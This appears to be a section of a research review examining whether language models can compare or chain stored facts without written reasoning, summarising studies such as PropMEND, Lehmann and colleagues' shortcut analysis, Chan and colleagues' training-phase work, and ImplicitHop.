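Thinking states scored as well as written reasoning, while feeding back vectors without words hardly helped. This fits the explanation that a model has trouble using a bridge entity until it has read the entity's name. But the scores do not separate held-out entities from familiar ones, so they don't show whether the skill transfers.

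The method may also depend on word order. On arithmetic problems, the model sometimes calculated the wrong quantity because it hadn't yet reached the question. Putting the question first in the problems it had got wrong raised overall accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%. For the same reason, the method might work better on "Which is warmer, Lisbon or London?" than on a question that names the cities first.

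### Learning how to store a fact usefully

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) comes closer to separating coverage from transfer. It trains a second network to alter the weight changes that training on a new fact would normally produce. During this training, the method applies the altered changes to the model, and the second network learns to reduce the average of −log p(answer | question) over questions that depend on the fact. Afterwards, adding a new fact requires only the fact itself.

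The table gives the scores of Llama 3.2 1B on questions about edited facts. It separates answers that appear in the new fact from those that don't.

| Method | Answer appears in the new fact | Answer does not appear in it |
|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary training helped only when the model could answer by repeating words from the fact. PropMEND also helped when the answer required other knowledge, and in those cases it did as well as putting the fact in the prompt. All the scores in the last column are low, partly because this small model often didn't know the other fact it needed.

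A second dataset avoided this problem by linking invented people to well-known places. For example, one fact is that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and a question asks for the currency of his country of birth. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the second network's practice data had included the well-known entities and the kinds of question, and 17.7% when it had included neither. The learned way of storing facts therefore worked for new statements about invented people, but much less well when the rest of the question was also unfamiliar.

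Other fine-tuning experiments also show transfer to entities absent from the composed training data. Mehri and Schütze taught a model a new relation about some places and tested it on others, and Vasudeva and colleagues did the same with a new way of asking for an attribute. But each answer depended on only one stored fact. To test comparisons this way, researchers could train a model on stories about every city but comparisons of only some of them, then test it on comparisons of the rest.

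## What released models do with facts they already know

Most of the experiments so far taught facts to a model under controlled conditions. Researchers can also ask a released model, without further training, to compare or chain facts it learned in pretraining. These tests cover much larger models, and facts that usually appeared in many different training texts.

Outsiders rarely know what a released model was trained on, which makes its answers hard to interpret. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, a right answer may repeat the training text, and a wrong one may mean only that the model saw too few such questions to learn what they mean. Asking the model for each fact separately rules out missing knowledge, but it doesn't rule out either of these explanations. Choosing pairs that people are unlikely to have compared helps only partly. A river on a list of the world's longest rivers has in effect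 been compared with every other river on the list, so it doesn't count as a held-out entity.

### GPT-4 on birth dates

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on people from about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies. It stated their birth dates correctly 99% of the time. When it had to compare two people's birth dates and answer directly, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1910. If it guessed whenever it didn't use both dates, and half of those guesses were right, then it used both dates for about 42% of the pairs in the first group and 5% in the second.

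Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the drop reflects the number of relevant examples in GPT-4's training data. The gap between the birth dates seems at least as likely a cause. If births are spread evenly over a period, the average gap between two of them is a third of that period, or about 17 years in the first group and less than 4 in the second. A model that could only roughly estimate when someone lived would do fairly well on the first group and badly on the second.

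In Allen-Zhu and Li's examples, GPT-4 answered correctly after writing out the dates. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on similar questions in May 2024. Both models are now far out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Choices that contradict the model's own values

Lehmann and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on ten released models with 1 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. Their questions cover ten attributes:

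- the populations of cities and countries
- the heights of buildings and mountains
- the lengths of rivers
- the capacities of stadiums
- the student numbers of universities
- the atomic numbers of chemical elements
- the hotness of chilli peppers
- the social media followings of well-known people

For most attributes they used the 1,000 or so most popular entities, which make about 500,000 possible pairs. They argue that most of these pairs are never compared anywhere on the web, so memorised answers should have little effect. This argument is reasonable for memorised answers about specific pairs, but a model could still have learned where an entity ranks.

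Each model chose between two entities directly and also gave a value for each entity when asked about it separately. Ranking the two entities by these values gave the right answer considerably more often than the direct choices did, so the models often chose wrongly even when their own values implied the right answer.

The smallest models chose barely better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. Better knowledge does not fully explain the improvement. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave values that ranked the entities more accurately than the values much bigger models gave, yet the bigger models chose correctly more often.

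The method favours the stated values in two ways. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each value in three wordings and kept the answer the model was most confident in, whereas they scored its choices on all 12 prompts. When an answer contained several valid numbers, they took the one closest to the truth. Leaving out the cases where Llama 3 8B gave no usable number may also have made its knowledge look better than it was. These were 11.4% of cases on average, and 47.6% for one attribute. Mistral-7B failed to give a number in only 0.8% of cases, so its result doesn't have this problem.

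### Order, fame and word association

To test what else influenced the choices, Lehmann and colleagues used their balanced set of questions, in which each cue favours the right answer half the time. They measured fame by page views. For word association, they used a separate set of word vectors to test whether a name was closer to words such as "longest" than to words such as "shortest". Word association can be badly wrong, as when it suggests that the Red Fort in India (33 metres) is taller than the Colonius tower in Germany (266 metres).

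The effect of each cue is expressed as a risk ratio:

RR = P(right | the cue favours the right answer) / P(right | the cue favours the wrong answer).

A ratio of 1 means that the cue has no effect.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the two names | The largest of the three shortcuts in every model, and almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
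| The model's own values | About 1.5 in the largest models, and lower in most small ones |

If Qwen3-1.7B is right half the time overall, a ratio of 2 means it is right on 67% of questions when the names are in the favourable order and 33% when they are reversed. Fame has a smaller effect. A model that is right 60% of the time with a ratio of 1.2 would score about 65% when the more famous entity is the right answer and 55% when it isn't.

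If overall accuracy is between 50% and 60%, the ratio of 1.5 for the model's own values means that the model agreed with them on only about 60% of these questions. A model that always followed its values would have an infinite ratio, because it would never be right when they ranked the entities wrongly. However, the balanced set makes the models look worse than ordinary questions would, because the model's values give the wrong ranking in half of it. Wrong rankings are probably most common when the values are close together or poorly known.

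Fame is a helpful cue for most of these attributes. For example, the more famous country has the larger population in 68% of pairs. But fame is misleading for chemical elements. The more famous element has the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because the most famous elements, such as hydrogen and oxygen, are light.

The models were also less accurate when asked for the smaller entity than for the larger one. This difference shrank with model size and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

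Lehmann and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict each language model's choices from the three shortcuts alone. It predicted between 59% and 70% of choices correctly, depending on the model. For the smallest models, the shortcuts predicted choices more accurately than the models' own stated values did. For larger models, the stated values were more accurate, although the shortcuts were nearly as accurate.

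### When a model follows its values

In many questions, the shortcuts and the model's values favoured the same answer, so Lehmann and colleagues couldn't tell from the answer which had mattered. They asked these questions again with the names swapped. In about 30% of them, the model kept its answer even though the shortcuts now favoured the other entity, and this share was similar for almost all the models. Small and medium-sized models often changed their answer to suit the new order.

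The researchers also looked at questions where a model's numerical values and the shortcuts pointed to different answers. The larger models tended to follow their values when these were far apart and the shortcuts when they were close. On a logarithmic scale, the average gap between the values was larger when the model followed them than when it followed the shortcuts, by about 0.79 standard deviations for the 32-billion-parameter models but only 0.04 for the 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models were also more likely to follow values that were accurate and that stayed the same when the researchers reworded the question.

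Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a choice between two strategies, and suggest that larger models are developing a sense of when their knowledge is reliable. A simpler explanation would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model adds up all the cues and picks x over y when

a(v(x) − v(y)) + b·order + c·fame > 0,

where v is the model's internal estimate of the value, and a, b and c are the weights it gives to each cue. A large gap in value then outweighs order and fame, and a small gap doesn't. A larger model would need only a higher a, with no judgement about its own reliability. The published analysis describes how the cues and choices go together, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

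### What written reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues tested written reasoning only on the three Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the models' choices by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the choices' agreement with the models' stated values by about the same amount. It made the effects of order, fame and word association negligible in the models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. In the smallest model, it reduced the effect of order, but that effect was still strong.

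Agreement stayed well below the nearly 100% expected if the models had written down both values and compared them. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several causes. Sometimes the model seemed to choose an answer first and then write down numbers that supported it. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning or exceeded the 1,024-token limit.

In other cases, Qwen3-32B recalled different numbers when it compared two entities. It gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier when asked about each separately. When asked which was lower, it gave about 1,482 and 1,547 metres in its reasoning and chose Mount Davis. That choice is correct, as the true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. The test counts it as contradicting the heights the model gave separately, although it follows from the heights in the reasoning. Unstable recall may therefore explain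 some of the disagreement between choices and stated values, including when the models answer directly.

Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models gained far more from written reasoning than Qwen3 did, but they had been trained to write out the two attributes before answering, and they recalled those attributes almost perfectly. Qwen3 had no such training for these questions, and it recalls river lengths and stadium capacities much less reliably.

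### How the shortcuts develop during pretraining

Lehmann and colleagues studied finished models. Chan and colleagues followed the same kind of behaviour through training, and found that models tend to start by picking the entity they have seen mentioned more often. Later, they tend to favour whichever name comes first, or whichever comes second. Models that get further begin to choose according to the true values.

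At each saved point in training, they fitted an equation to predict whether the model would choose the first of two entities:

p = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂)).

Here n₁ and n₂ are how often the training text has mentioned each entity so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true values, and σ turns the total into a probability. They tested every pair in both orders, so b measures the preference for a position. They then removed one term at a time and defined the current phase by the term whose removal made the predictions worst.

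They first applied this to small models trained on ordinary text with different amounts of added comparison sentences. The preference for frequently mentioned countries peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000, however many comparisons the text contained. After that, a model trained on too few comparisons kept choosing by position. When comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, the model chose by position for a shorter time and then followed the true areas. At 1%, it skipped the position phase. By the end of the 1% run, leaving out the true areas reduced the accuracy of the predictions by 18 percentage points.

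Ordinary text mentions some countries far more often than others. In OLMo-2's pretraining data, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they also balanced the added comparisons, the phase almost disappeared and the true areas became important earliest. This is good evidence that uneven mentions cause the early shortcut, because the researchers changed the data themselves. However, selecting different passages also changes the topics covered, which the researchers could not control for.

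The early preference never disappeared completely. At the end of training on ordinary, uneven text, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

### OLMo-2 from 1 to 32 billion weights

The phases appeared in the same order in the OLMo-2 models, which were trained without added comparison sentences. Only the 13B and 32B versions reached the last phase. The table gives their accuracy on the areas of countries.

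| Model | Best score in the first 20 billion tokens | Score at the end of the main pretraining stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 61.5% | 84.5% |

The two smaller models got worse after trillions of further tokens. Their early scores are about what fame alone could produce. Area and number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so if both are roughly normally distributed on those scales, always choosing the more frequently mentioned country would be right with probability

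1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π ≈ 0.71.

Always choosing the more famous country would have scored higher than the 7B model's final 64.7% and only slightly lower than the 13B model's 74.4%. Without the breakdown by cue, a reader could easily mistake the 7B model's score for evidence of a partial ability to compare.

The 32B model's result is more convincing. At the end of the stage, it was right in both orders for 78.1% of pairs and wrong in both for 9.1%, while its choice on the remaining 12.8% depended on the order. It did less well on some other attributes. When it compared universities by their number of students, it was right in both orders for 53.2% of pairs, and its choice depended on the order for 37.5%.

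Chan and colleagues tested this model on nine attributes, asking about each in both directions. After 9 billion tokens of training, the best predictor of its choices on 15 of the 18 kinds of question was how often each entity is mentioned. These 15 included eight of the nine kinds that asked for the smaller or earlier entity, where the more frequently mentioned one is usually wrong. The model was therefore favouring frequently mentioned entities and had not learned the task even in part.

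The first public versions of OLMo-2 had already been trained on several billion tokens, so Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training to study earlier stages. Frequency was the dominant cue from step 200 onwards for seven of the nine attributes.

Chan and colleagues call the last phase "the correct algorithm", a stronger claim than their method supports. The equation shows that the choices follow the true values, but not that the model retrieves two values and compares them. Their main runs held out no entities. The small model passed their check on held-out pairs, but a model could pass it using either stored values or learned ranks. The phases do show that a model can stop relying on fame and order, and that training on ordinary text can be sufficient for this if the model is large enough.

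### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) did not test comparisons in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* because guessing is hard to rule out when a question has only two possible answers. They used two-hop questions instead, which usually have many possible answers but allow other shortcuts. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because it associates her with that country, without recalling her birth year.

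They took several precautions:

- They removed questions whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents.
- They asked each question again with the starting entity left out, and discarded it for any model that still got it right.
- They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts.
- They discarded answers that named the bridge entity first, since these amount to written reasoning.

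This left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models. The table gives the results for the two best.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions, since the bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of them and a country in only 166. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its overall score rose to 92.8%, so it had little trouble with the questions themselves.

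Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because pretraining text often presents facts about countries together or combines them. This fits the small-transformer experiments, where a fact worked as the second step only if the network had used it that way in training. The first step may also contribute, since in Mistral 7B the researchers could recover the bridge entity from the model's internal state more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

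On a similar set of questions built without these precautions, the average score was about three times as high. In 2023, Press and colleagues had used an influential set of questions to measure the "compositionality gap", or how often a model knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong. They found that larger models improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them. Yang and colleagues examined the same questions and found that for 85% of them, the starting entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public corpus. This doesn't prove that any model used the association, but it means the true gap could be wider than Press and colleagues measured.

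The researchers had the full training data for one model, OLMo 7B, and could check every sequence. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model knew both single facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The starting entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training sequences. The successes are few, but they are unusually clean evidence that ordinary pretraining can teach a model to combine facts from separate texts.

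### Direct answers from more recent models

Newer models do much better. An informal evaluation posted online in January 2026 used questions that link unrelated topics through a number, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
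| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance when a question needed four steps.

The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without the counting, the two-hop scores were 17% and 46%. Allen-Zhu and Li had found no benefit from meaningless tokens in their much smaller biography models, so the ability to use such tokens may depend on size or on more varied training.

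Gemini 3 Pro's score is less certain than the others because its written reasoning can't be switched off. The evaluator counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some responses might have involved hidden reasoning. The evaluator put the chance that this seriously inflated the score at slightly under 10%.

In a second part of the evaluation, which is closer to comparison, models had to add two numerical facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which a composer died. As in a comparison, the question identifies both facts, so the model can retrieve them in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right with counting, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% with five repetitions of the question. Guessing would rarely produce the right number, and few people would have had a reason to publish such sums.

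When the models then had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, accuracy fell to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were much more accurate at combining two stored facts than at using the result to look up a third.

These sums are probably the best evidence that large released models can use two stored values at once without writing them down. A sum needs both exact values, while a comparison often needs only rough ones, so a model that can add two facts should usually be able to compare them. The entities' fame or the order of their names might still bias its answers. Nobody seems to have repeated Lehmann and colleagues' balanced test on models this capable, so we don't know how much these shortcuts still affect them.

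### The same kind of question with the facts in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* separates the difficulty of chaining facts from that of retrieving them. It builds questions of one to six steps from Wikidata and tests DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on them with written reasoning switched off. In one condition, the models must recall facts that they stated correctly when asked for each one separately. In another, the prompt supplies the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, so the models cannot answer from memory.

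With the facts in the prompt, all three models answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions correctly. Without the facts in the prompt, they answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly, and no more than 12% of four-step questions. Since the models' weights already held every fact, most of the two-step errors must come from difficulty using facts stored there.

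The real gap may be even larger, because some of the correct answers from memory may come from shortcuts. The researchers removed chains whose non-adjacent entities had a direct link in Wikidata, but unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not search a large body of text for other associations. These shortcuts aren't possible in the other condition because its names are invented.

Longer chains were difficult even with the facts in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three steps to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also use memory, accuracy at six steps was between 36% and 71%, higher than with either the prompt or memory alone.

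Models can also fail at two-step tasks when all the information is in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* includes a second task in which the prompt lists the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models correctly named a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two links away takes more than two lookups, because each point can have several neighbours and the answer must not be a direct neighbour of the starting point.

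Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, reports failures on a much simpler question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then lists which of them was born in the same year as each of three other people. The model has to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

The study tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. Most scored within five percentage points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. With the same amount of unrelated text, the transformers still retrieved a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so they failed to follow the link between statements they could find individually.

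These results probably differ from those in *ImplicitHop* because the models differ. The models in Part 4.2 had received only pretraining, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were trained further, and some of them are far larger. No experiment has separated the effects of size, the amount of pretraining and later training. Until one does, a small model's failure to combine stored facts is weak evidence of a retrieval problem, unless the same model succeeds when the prompt supplies those facts.
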